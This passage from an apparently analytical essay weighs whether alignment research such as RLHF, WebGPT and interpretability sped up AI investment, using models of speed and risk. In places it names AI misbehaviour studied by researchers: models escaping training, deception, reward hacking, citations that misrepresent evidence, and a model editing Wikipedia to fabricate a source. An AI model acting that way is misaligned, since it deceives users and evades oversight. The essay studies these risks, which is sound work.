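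The published research gives Christiano some support. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier uses of human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story generation, by researchers at many institutions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) described another alternative seven months before ChatGPT's launch. A person writes a comment on a model's answer, the model produces several revisions, and a scoring function picks the one that best reflects the comment. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions. On a test of removing offensive words from sentences, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 35.6%, so the revising step did not depend on RLHF. The smallest models succeeded less than 2% of the time. This was a toy task, but it suggests that several ways to build better assistants were becoming feasible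 as base models grew.

None of this shows when a company would have followed one of those routes to a popular product. Christiano expected that people would have recognised the models' abilities by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. But GPT-4 also drew on years of OpenAI's research on human feedback, so without that research the recognition might have come later.

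Christiano had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to debate and to breaking hard problems into parts. He expected these methods to begin working on models about the size of Curie, a GPT-3 model with roughly 7 billion parameters, but they turned out to need models about 100 times larger. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited small models. He considered this the best argument against the value of the work. It lowers *B*, the benefit to safety, whatever the effect on investment was.

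### What later training methods add

Since 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, researchers have found ways to train on human preferences without the separate reward model used in RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists several, including direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023).

The mathematics shows why the reward model is dispensable. In its last step, RLHF as used for InstructGPT maximises the average of

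*r* − β log(π/π₀),

where *r* is the reward for a response, π is the probability that the model gives it, π₀ is the probability that the supervised model would have given it, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. At the maximum, *r* equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. The difference then depends only on the two models' probabilities. A developer can put it into the 2017 formula for human choices and fit the language model directly to people's rankings, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Another method on the list, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, does not even need rankings, only a verdict on whether each output is desirable.

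These results make it more plausible that OpenAI could have built something like ChatGPT without RLHF in the strict sense. They do not show that it could have done so without human judgements, which all these methods use. They also do not show how soon the alternatives would have arrived, because their inventors already knew how valuable this kind of training was.

Christiano predicted that RLHF would become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have since come to rely more on post-training for improvements. This makes it harder to dismiss fine-tuning research as commercially minor. But post-training includes more than RLHF, and a method's importance in 2026 is weak evidence about whether it or the chat interface brought in the money in 2023.

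### The leverage of RLHF

Whether RLHF passes Cotra's threshold of $100 of investment per dollar of research depends on how much the research cost and what share of the investment is attributed to it. The table uses $100 million and $10 million as illustrative research costs.

| Investment due to the research | Ratio if it cost $100 million | Ratio if it cost $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, all of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
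| $5 billion, his minimum share for RLHF | 50 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| $1 billion, a tenth of the credit | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

The answers range from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it. The cost depends on which work one counts. The summarisation project alone would have cost far less than everything from the first Atari experiments to ChatGPT, but it also deserves less of the credit, so it would be a mistake to divide the investment caused by the whole programme by the cost of one paper.

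Replaceability lowers the ratios. Suppose that ChatGPT caused spending of $10 billion a year and that GPT-4 would otherwise have caused the same spending three and a half months later. ChatGPT's release then added about $2.9 billion. Even if all of that is attributed to the research, the ratio is 29 to 1 at the higher cost and 290 to 1 at the lower. Habryka's multiplier raises the ratios again. If each of these dollars did three to five times as much harm as the average dollar spent on AI, the $2.9 billion would count as $9–15 billion, and the ratios would be roughly 90–150 to 1 and 900–1,500 to 1. On these assumptions, the ratio would clearly exceed the threshold at the lower research cost and be close to it at the higher.

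The threshold also depends on how much good the research did. Christiano thought early work on RLHF had significant value, partly because more complex proposals build on it. If the delay in getting debate to work made the early start less useful, the research would have done net harm at a lower ratio.

### What one case can establish

ChatGPT shows that a product trained with alignment methods can be followed by a very large increase in investment. Cotra's argument that such effects are unlikely has to account for this case. But the case became famous because the product succeeded, so a funder cannot use it alone to estimate how often alignment research has effects on this scale. That estimate would also have to include the projects that attracted no investment.

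The case also cannot show how much each ingredient contributed to ChatGPT's success, because the ingredients may have depended on one another. If ChatGPT needed a strong base model, training on human feedback and a free chat interface, removing any one of them might have prevented most of its success. Each would then get credit for most of the success, and the credits would add up to far more than the total. A commenter compared this to two founders who would never have started their company without each other. Habryka and Christiano can therefore both be right when Habryka says RLHF was necessary and Christiano says the interface mattered enormously.

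A developer could learn more by randomly assigning users of the same chatbot to a supervised version or an RLHF version and comparing how many in each group subscribe. That would measure how much RLHF adds to revenue. It would not show how investors respond to that revenue, or whether a competitor would soon have offered them the same opportunity to invest.

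## Other cases: web search with citations, and interpretability

OpenAI's WebGPT, the project that prompted Hilton's proposal, is a more direct test of truthfulness research than ChatGPT. The team built it to give accurate answers that people could check, and OpenAI added a similar feature to ChatGPT within 15 months. Two more cases come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In one, engineers used a safety finding to design faster models. In the other, researchers found a way to detect truth inside a model, which had less obvious commercial value.

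### How WebGPT worked

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model used a text-only web browser:

1. It received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the part of the web page in view. It replied with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link or scrolling.
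2. One command quoted a passage, which the software stored with the page's title and domain. The model saw only a new summary after each command, so it had no other memory of earlier steps.
3. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it wrote an answer based on the stored passages.

GPT-3 could not use these commands at first, so the researchers trained it to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward. People preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

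The quoted passages made these comparisons practical because judges could check whether the passages supported an answer, which is much easier than researching the subject independently.

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over answers from the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the highest-voted Reddit answers. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were well above GPT-3's with Lin and colleagues' careful prompt, but below their human participant's.

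WebGPT sometimes relied on bad sources. It answered a question about wishes by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewarded citations that judges found convincing, even if those citations misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Citations could also lead users to trust the answers too much.

The results also bear on whether truthfulness and computing power are complements. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3 over the same sizes. Larger versions of WebGPT also chose from more draft answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. But producing more drafts also takes more computing power. The largest version could take up to 100 browsing actions for each of its 64 drafts, or 6,400 per question. Extra computing power therefore improved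 truthfulness when combined with search and human feedback, but not for GPT-3 alone.

### Earlier and parallel work

Other teams had already connected language models to outside sources. REALM and RAG, two systems from 2020, convert a question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *p*. The probability of retrieving a passage is proportional to e^(*q*·*p*), so closer matches are more likely to inform the answer. In 2021, Facebook's BlenderBot 2.0 wrote its own internet search queries. According to *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), searching reduced the rate at which the chatbot made up information from 9.1% to 3.0%.

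Google published its chatbot LaMDA a month after WebGPT. As *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) explains, one part of LaMDA drafted a reply, and another queried tools such as a search system until it had enough information to correct the draft. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured groundedness, the share of responses making claims about the world that authoritative sources support. Larger models held better conversations but remained far below human levels of groundedness. Fine-tuning LaMDA to imitate people who looked up claims improved groundedness much more than scale did.

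DeepMind's GopherCite followed in March 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* and described WebGPT as partly concurrent work. Their software forced the model's quotations to match the source word for word. Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to one set of factual questions plausible and well supported, and 67% of its answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions. When it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues also found, using TruthfulQA, that a genuine quotation can support a false claim.

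In September 2022, DeepMind extended this approach to a dialogue agent, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues). The researchers trained Sparrow on people's preferences and on their judgements of whether it had broken any of 23 rules. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, the answer was plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time.

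The two DeepMind systems are limited evidence that others would have done this work anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, worked on both, and DeepMind might not have built either without the alignment community. Facebook and Google, however, had commercial reasons to connect chatbots to search, and their systems show that others were already pursuing the basic idea.

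Hilton made a narrower argument about replaceability. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he wrote that a version of WebGPT built purely for capabilities would have put much less emphasis on human feedback. Some support comes from Glaese and colleagues, who developed Sparrow and noted that LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and SeeKeR, another search-based chatbot, did not use reinforcement learning. LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 collected ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons between them. But this difference was shrinking. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), published eight months after WebGPT, studied how to improve internet-connected chatbots with human feedback.

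### From WebGPT to products

OpenAI introduced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT in March 2023. TechCrunch reported that it used Bing and showed its sources. According to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023), it could fetch information but not submit forms. WebGPT had similar limits. Nakano and colleagues had considered the danger that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer.

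In its announcement *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI wrote that past work had motivated the browsing feature, naming WebGPT first, then GopherCite, BlenderBot 2.0 and LaMDA 2. This is good evidence that WebGPT influenced the plugin. The other three systems came from competitors, which is also evidence that OpenAI could have found the idea elsewhere.

Perplexity, an "answer engine" that replies in prose with links to its sources, launched in December 2022, and Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot in February 2023, both before the plugin. Microsoft already owned a search engine, so it had an obvious reason to combine it with a chatbot. OpenAI built search into ChatGPT in late 2024. These products resemble WebGPT, but the resemblance does not show that WebGPT led to them.

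The timing also makes it unlikely that citations set off the investment boom. TechCrunch noted that before the plugin, ChatGPT's knowledge stopped at around September 2021. Microsoft and Google were rushing to respond to ChatGPT before it could look anything up. WebGPT may have contributed in a different way, since Schulman and Hilton worked on both projects and could apply what they had learned about human feedback. That would be part of RLHF's effect, so including it under WebGPT as well would count it twice.

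Suppose search with citations eventually attracted $1 billion of extra AI spending a month, and would have arrived three months later without WebGPT. WebGPT's share would then be at most $3 billion, by the earlier rule for research that brings a result forward. If competitors would have released search with citations just as soon without WebGPT, WebGPT's share would be zero.

### Hilton's forecast

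Hilton also expected few people outside the alignment community to work on negligent falsehoods soon. If this was right, truthfulness research was hard to replace, so it would have a larger effect on investment in scaling.

If the prediction was about false statements in general, it was already wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues published their LaMDA paper in the same month, and said they measured groundedness because language models tend to produce plausible but incorrect statements. By September 2023, there was enough research on reducing hallucination with outside knowledge for a survey.

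The prediction was more accurate for negligent falsehoods as Hilton defined them. Groundedness measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the system could have known the claim was false. For example, a system that makes a true claim no authority has published is ungrounded but not negligent. Artificial Analysis's index and the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, both from 2025, are closer to Hilton's definition, but they do not check whether the model could have avoided each error.

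The broader reading matters more for the investment argument. Customers want fewer false answers whether or not those answers count as negligent, and companies working on hallucination can sell them much the same improvement. Work on Hilton's precise target may have been rare for about three years, but other work commonly brought similar commercial benefits.

### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability can make models easier to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so AI systems that nobody understands can't be used to make them. But the case that most worried alignment researchers began with a finding about how models learn from their prompts.

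Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the ones before it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied parts of this mechanism that they called induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor", the head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms". Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of what transformers can learn from examples in a prompt.

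Attention is expensive for long texts, because doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by summarising what they have read in a fixed number of values. In the standard notation, *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the summary and *y*ᵢ is the output:

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

The model learns values for *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. With an efficient algorithm, doubling the text's length only slightly more than doubles the computation, but these models were worse at language than transformers.

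To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. One, named after induction heads, required a model to recall the token that had followed a special marker. The other required it to recall the value paired with a given key. An earlier state space model, S4D, scored 35.6% on the first and 86% on the second, while attention scored 100% on both.

Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, with the missing abilities. One component keeps a record of recent tokens, another stores information for longer, and multiplying their signals lets the model compare tokens. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the toy tasks. Fu and colleagues also measured its perplexity on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

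| Model, about 125 million parameters | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

A larger hybrid generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Olsson and colleagues' argument clearly influenced Fu and colleagues, who cited it when they introduced the toy tasks. It is less clear how much that influence mattered, because the key-and-value task came from separate research and could have exposed much of the same weakness.

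*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, presented H3 as a real example of a risk that had seemed mostly theoretical. It also named Hyena, a later design that builds on H3. One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to the best models, because most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow.

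That assessment needs qualifying, because Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead researchers, went on to co-design Mamba, whose basic block builds on H3's. Companies including AI21 Labs and IBM have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Some commercial models can therefore be traced back to work on induction heads, though each step also added new ideas. These models are a small part of the market, and their faster processing may reduce the computing power a company needs for each job, even if it attracts more customers.

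The commenters also disagreed about whether interpretability helps capabilities or alignment more. One thought it would mostly help capabilities, because they are easier to improve and more people work on them. Another pointed out that this does not follow. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable method could be very valuable for a problem that has none. By this reasoning, having more people work on capabilities makes it more likely that they will use an interpretability finding, but also that they could have made similar progress without it.

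Interpretability's influence may extend beyond the papers that acknowledge it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford, credits studies of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. But it counts informal, partly intuitive analysis as interpretability work, and engineers trying to improve a model would probably do much of that analysis whatever alignment researchers did.

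### Finding truth in a model's activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for representations of truth inside models without using labels for which answers were correct. They wanted a method that would still work when human judges could not recognise the truth.

They turned each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one for each answer, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each statement a probability of being true. If the probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probe minimises

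(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes giving both statements 50%. Probabilities of 90% and 20% produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while probabilities of 50% and 50% produce a loss of 0.25.

Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best method that used the models' own answers. In one test, Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the model UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

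However, a probe can also achieve zero loss by detecting any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as whether a particular person would agree with it. The formula also does not determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave higher accuracy, and described how one could in principle choose without labels. Other researchers soon published criticism, including *Still no lie detector for language models* and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

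A company had little reason to build a product on this method in 2022. Probes trained with correct answers scored 83.7% in the same tests, and a company that sells answers to ordinary questions can usually get some correct ones for training. The method has an advantage on questions that nobody can check, but customers would also struggle to confirm that it worked on those.

In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that probes were helping to detect misuse of Gemini, Google's main language model. But those probes detect dangerous requests, not false statements, and researchers had trained probes on labeled data for years before Burns and colleagues' work. Google's use of probes is therefore weak evidence that research on truth led to a product.

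### Comparing the cases

| | Is the influence documented? | Would others have done it? | How soon? | Did spending follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Yes, OpenAI named it as a motive for ChatGPT's browsing plugin | Very likely, since BlenderBot 2.0 and LaMDA already used search | Probably within months | The boom began before ChatGPT could search |
| Induction heads | Yes, in the paper on H3 | Plausibly, since other tests showed a similar weakness | Unknown | Companies built later hybrids, but the finding's share is unclear |
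| Probes that find truth without labels | Yes, in later research | Less clear, since its advantage was scientific more than commercial | Unknown | Some research funding followed |

Some of the research funding came from businesses. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to Burns and colleagues' work, acknowledges the AI company Stability AI and the cloud provider CoreWeave as well as Open Philanthropy. Funding such a study is very different from buying chips to train a larger model.

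In these cases, clearly documented influence does not coincide with large effects on investment. Written acknowledgements credit WebGPT and the work on induction heads, but little spending can be traced to either. A great deal of money followed ChatGPT, but researchers still dispute how much of it to attribute to RLHF. An acknowledgement shows where an idea came from, but measuring the idea's effect on investment requires estimating what would have happened without it.

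### Which cases people remember

These cases are all unusual in that people still discuss them. Even the probes, the least commercial of them, come from a well-known paper. Most alignment projects receive far less attention, and nobody asks whether they affected investment.

Suppose 5 out of 100 projects noticeably increase spending on scaling, and people later remember 4 of those 5 as cautionary examples but only 2 of the other 95. Someone who studied only the 6 remembered projects would estimate that 67% of projects noticeably increase spending, when the true rate is 5%.

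Secrecy can bias the estimate in the other direction. A company that uses a published safety result in a commercial model does not have to say so, and its engineers may not remember where they got the idea. Some projects with large effects may therefore never be identified.

The commenter who doubted H3's importance also noted that so few advances last that each case provides little evidence, yet a single lasting one could have a very large effect. If one project in 50 has such an effect, a researcher would need to follow 149 projects to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The researcher would also need to choose them before knowing the results, for example by listing every alignment project that a funder supported in a given year. Checking patents, product announcements and engineers' recollections for each project would give a better estimate than adding more famous examples.

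## Whether faster scaling would be a net harm

A truthfulness project that brings extra money into scaling does net harm only if faster scaling is itself harmful (premise 4) and the harm outweighs what the project adds to safety (premise 5). In the inequality *I* × *h* > *B*, *h* is the average harm from each extra dollar. Christiano and Cotra both gave reasons to think that *h* is small or might even be negative.

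### Less time to prepare

The main argument against faster scaling is that it could leave too little time to prepare. Researchers need time to find out how AI systems fail and to fix the failures, and governments need time to write rules and hire people who can enforce them. If dangerous systems arrive sooner and this work does not speed up, less of it will be done when they arrive.

Faster scaling can also make the remaining time less useful. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra hoped that researchers would first meet serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. One such problem is a model that behaves well only until it has escaped its training. She wanted researchers to have time to study these problems carefully, without having to deal with emergencies or worry about competitors. Extra investment brings in more competitors, which makes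 that time harder to protect. It may also make regulation harder, as Habryka feared.

The amount of safety work lost to faster scaling depends on why the field grows. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety in the last year before dangerous systems arrive. If the field grows on a fixed schedule because training researchers takes years, then arriving a week earlier loses 1,000 person-weeks of work, or about 19 person-years. If it grows because people see more capable systems, the growth also happens a week earlier, and the loss is smaller because the missing week is from the years when few people worked on the problem.

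Christiano leaned towards the second view. He wrote in a footnote later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm and might even be good, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. Both views are probably partly right. Impressive systems can attract researchers and grants quickly, but legislative and court procedures take about as long however capable the systems are.

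### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that slowing AI by avoiding RLHF would create an overhang. People would take longer to realise what AI systems can do. Progress would be slower until then, and faster and more abrupt afterwards. Similarly, he argued that if developers spend less now, they can increase their spending more quickly later because they start from a lower level. He thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

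Christiano held this view because he believed people will do most of the effective safety work when they have systems much closer to being dangerous. Researchers can observe interesting forms of deception in such systems, or of reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A delay followed by a rush would therefore replace time when safety work is most useful with time when it is least useful. Christiano expected this to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

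A simple formula shows what this conclusion requires. Suppose a delay adds *p* months at an early stage, and developers later make up a fraction *c* of them by moving faster. Let *w* be the value of an early month of safety work, as a fraction of the value of a month spent close to dangerous systems. The delay adds *p* early months and removes *cp* later ones, so the net gain, measured in later months, is

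*p* × (*w* − *c*).

If the delay is 10 months, early months are worth half as much as later ones (*w* = 0.5), and developers make up 40% of the delay (*c* = 0.4), the gain is 10 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1 month. If developers made up none of the delay, the gain would be 5 months, so the overhang cancels 80% of the benefit. The delay does harm only if *c* is greater than *w*. When early work is almost as useful as later work, developers must make up almost the whole delay to cancel its benefit.

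Gan's model offers one way to estimate *c*. In its baseline scenario, a lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. The lab's computing power doubles every 6 months and its capacity for research doubles every 12. Suppose the lab stops capability research for the first 6 months while its computing power keeps growing. By Gan's equations, it finishes in month *t*, where

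2^(*t*/12) − 2^(6/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

Each side of the equation is the research capacity the lab must accumulate. The solution is about 20.4 months, so a 6-month pause delays the end by 2.4 months, and the lab makes up the other 3.6 months, or 60% of the pause. The lab also does all of its research in 14.4 months instead of 18, which is the abrupt progress that Christiano feared. On these figures, the pause adds useful time for safety work only if an early month is worth more than 60% of a later one.

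The overhang argument is close to its strongest when a lab pauses research while its data centres keep growing. If investors never fund the extra data centres, the lab can't use them to catch up later. Progress should therefore catch up much less fully after a shortage of hardware than after a lack of public awareness, which ChatGPT changed within weeks. Research that affects investment in scaling affects both hardware and public awareness.

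As for *w*, early safety work is worth less only to the extent that it doesn't carry over to later systems. The history of RLHF gives evidence in both directions. OpenAI reused the formula from the Atari experiments for InstructGPT, but debate and similar methods needed much larger models. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge never loses value as systems become more capable, so a lab should do more of its safety research early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the 18 months to reverse this.

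If Christiano is right that most useful safety work has to wait for more dangerous systems, then early alignment research, including the truthfulness research of 2021 and 2022, was probably less useful. A low *w* therefore reduces *B* as well as *h*. Because this lowers both sides of the inequality, a low *w* does not by itself show whether the research did more good than harm.

### The tax analogy

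Christiano had a more general objection to slowing AI by avoiding work that makes it do what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would be more painful and the public would oppose new ones. That might suit someone who wants lower taxes, he wrote, but would probably be counterproductive for someone who wants to reduce the harm taxes do to society. He thought RLHF did not appear to increase the abilities that directly make AI dangerous, and affected risk mainly by making AI more useful.

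The analogy separates the amount of AI in use from the harm each use does. Suppose that avoiding truthfulness research reduces the use of AI by 10% but makes each use 20% more harmful. Total harm is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it was, so society is worse off even though it uses less AI.

This is a strong objection to keeping AI untruthful on purpose. It has less force against a researcher who works on another safety problem instead, because that work also reduces harm. The analogy also implies that the harm from AI is continuous, like tax, and that people can reduce it later. If the main danger is an irreversible catastrophe, more years to prepare could be worth a great deal of everyday inconvenience.

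### Who is in power

Cotra was not fully convinced that acceleration is bad, because she thought the effect of timing depends in extremely complicated ways on who is in power and what the world is like when transformative AI arrives. She also thought scaling up models could do good or harm, depending on who did it and how.

This is a reason to lower the estimate of *h*, but not necessarily to zero. Suppose there is a 70% chance that arriving a year earlier does 10 units of harm and a 30% chance that it does 10 units of good. The expected harm is still 4 units. Someone who has no idea whether the politics of the near future will be better or worse than those of later years should count the political effect as zero, but should still count the loss of research time as a harm.

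Anyone who favours acceleration on these grounds needs a reason to prefer the near future. For example, the most careful developers might be ahead now but likely to lose their lead. But truthfulness research can also attract money to their less careful rivals, especially if the researchers publish their methods.

### Differential progress

People who accept that speed is harmful can still support research that speeds up dangerous AI capabilities a little if it advances safety more. This approach is called differential progress. Gan traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about "differential technological development" in 2002 and 2014. Bostrom advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for research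 funders and governments, who can influence the order in which technologies arrive even when they cannot stop any of them.

The difficulty is in deciding what "more" means. Suppose an AI system can cause serious harm in 100 ways, and its developers know how to prevent 50 of them. A research project makes the system more capable and also teaches the developers new safeguards:

| | Before the project | After the project |
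|---|---|---|
| Ways to cause serious harm | 100 | 200 |
| Ways that developers can prevent | 50 | 120 |
| Share prevented | 50% | 60% |
| Ways that remain | 50 | 80 |

Safety has grown by 140% and capability by 100%, so the ratio of safety to capability has improved, even though the number of unprevented dangers has risen from 50 to 80. The ratio improves when the project adds more than 50 safeguards for every 100 new dangers, but the number of unprevented dangers falls only when it adds more than 100.

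Cotra's $100 threshold is also a comparison of ratios, so a project could pass her test and still increase total risk. To know whether it does, we need an account of how safety and capability combine to produce risk. Two papers from 2026 propose such accounts.

### Speed and risk in Gan's model

In Gan's model, the danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The risk of this in any month is

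(state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−*S*).

State risk is the danger from each month that AI spends at a given level of capability, and step risk is the danger from each further gain in capability. Adding about 0.69 to *S*, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the risk. Moving faster reduces the months spent at each dangerous level but leaves less time to build *S*. Step risk is no reason to move faster, because the lab has to make the same gains in capability at any speed.

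Gan took the main risk estimates from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan assumed that half of the risk is state risk and that half of the safety learning at this allocation requires no dedicated computing power.

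Gan's results address premise 4. Gan considered a lab that had raised the safety share to about 15% by taking computing power from customers. Moving another percentage point of computing power from customers to capability research would raise the lab's cumulative risk by about 0.010, because less safety knowledge would be available at each stage. It would also lower the risk by about 0.002, because the lab would spend less time at dangerous levels. Speed is therefore harmful on balance. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the same change would raise the risk by about 0.006 and lower it by 0.009, so speed would help. The two effects cancel out when safety research is about 16% as productive as in the baseline.

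The answer did not change when Gan varied the proportion of state risk from 25% to 75%, or the starting chance of catastrophe from 5% to 90%. But these checks are not fully independent, because in each case Gan reset the productivity of safety research to fit a judgement that a 12-month pause would greatly reduce the danger (from 75% to 40% in the baseline). The model's answer largely follows from that judgement, so someone who doubts the judgement has no reason to accept that slowing down helps.

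The model also complicates the overhang argument. Gan notes that if a lab pauses while its computing power grows, it then passes through dangerous levels faster, which can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during the pause. Abrupt progress is therefore not always worse, although it leaves less time for the work near dangerous systems that Christiano valued most.

Gan assumes in most of the analysis that safety research does not advance capability. To test this and other assumptions, Gan considered a regulator who must fix the division of computing power before knowing how safety research works, while limiting how much service customers lose. Gan compared 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research does not advance capability, the regulator's choice raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the choice of a regulator who knew how safety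 research works.

With spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points, given an 11.5% limit on lost service and the assumption that customers can eventually use all the computing power that capability research frees. Finding out in advance whether spillover existed would remove this gap, but finding out whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. This is because safety research with spillover delays progress less, so customers lose less service, and a regulator who knew this would fit more safety research within the limit. When Gan changed other parameters in 12 ways, the gap was at least 7.2 points with spillover and at most 1.13 without it.

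These figures measure the loss from not knowing about spillover, not the harm from spillover itself. They support measuring a method's effect on capability before deciding how much to spend on the method. But they leave out the investment effect, because the model takes the supply of computing power as given.

### A critical level of overlap

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from Tan's earlier model of a race between companies. In that model, each company may release its AI too early for fear that a rival will release first, even when the expected damage makes the release worse than doing nothing. If the winner takes everything, any expected damage creates this trap.

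Kapelko imagines an independent body that helps companies share data and computing power. Sharing speeds up the race, so the body charges a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the expected damage from the extra speed. It spends the money on alignment research, which makes a safe release more likely and can eventually remove the trap.

The outcome depends on overlap, the fraction ρ of the funded work that advances capability instead of safety. Kapelko derives a critical level,

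ρ_crit = *u* / (*u* + *v*).

Here *u* is the product of the time spent on safety research before release, the distance still to go before companies want to release, and the amount of safety learning that each dollar buys. *v* is the remaining safety gap multiplied by the strength with which overlapping work speeds up capability. Below the critical level, enough funding lets safety arrive before the dangerous release. The funding required is proportional to 1/(*u*(1 − ρ) − *v*ρ). For example, if *u* = 3 and *v* = 1, the critical level is 75%:

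| Overlap | Funding required, compared with no overlap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times |
| 25% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 3 times |
| 70% | 15 times |
| 75% or more | No amount is enough |

If companies are half as far from wanting to release, *u* falls to 1.5 and the critical level falls to 60%. It can therefore be safe to fund a research portfolio generously now but harmful to expand it as the race nears its end. The critical level rises when learning about safety takes fewer resources and falls when leakage into capability is stronger.

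These results assume, for simplicity, that safety learning proceeds at its current rate throughout the research period. Kapelko also works out a stricter version, in which safety accumulates over time. In this version, when funding is already very large, multiplying it by 100 cuts the time needed for safety to about a tenth, but cuts the time until release to about a hundredth. Very large funding therefore backfires at any overlap above zero, and only a limited range of funding can work. The stricter version strengthens the case for reducing overlap but makes the model's conclusions about how much to spend more fragile.

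Kapelko estimates none of the parameters from data, but proposes measuring ρ with the correlations from *Safetywashing*. Those correlations are measured across finished models, so TruthfulQA's correlation of about 81% does not mean that 81% of the money spent on truthfulness makes models more capable.

The measure also omits the investment effect, since a model that learns to decline questions can become more valuable without becoming more accurate. Including this effect in Kapelko's equations would mean counting investor-funded scaling as part of the leakage, which requires the same estimates of *I* that researchers dispute for ChatGPT.

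### If alignment is never finished

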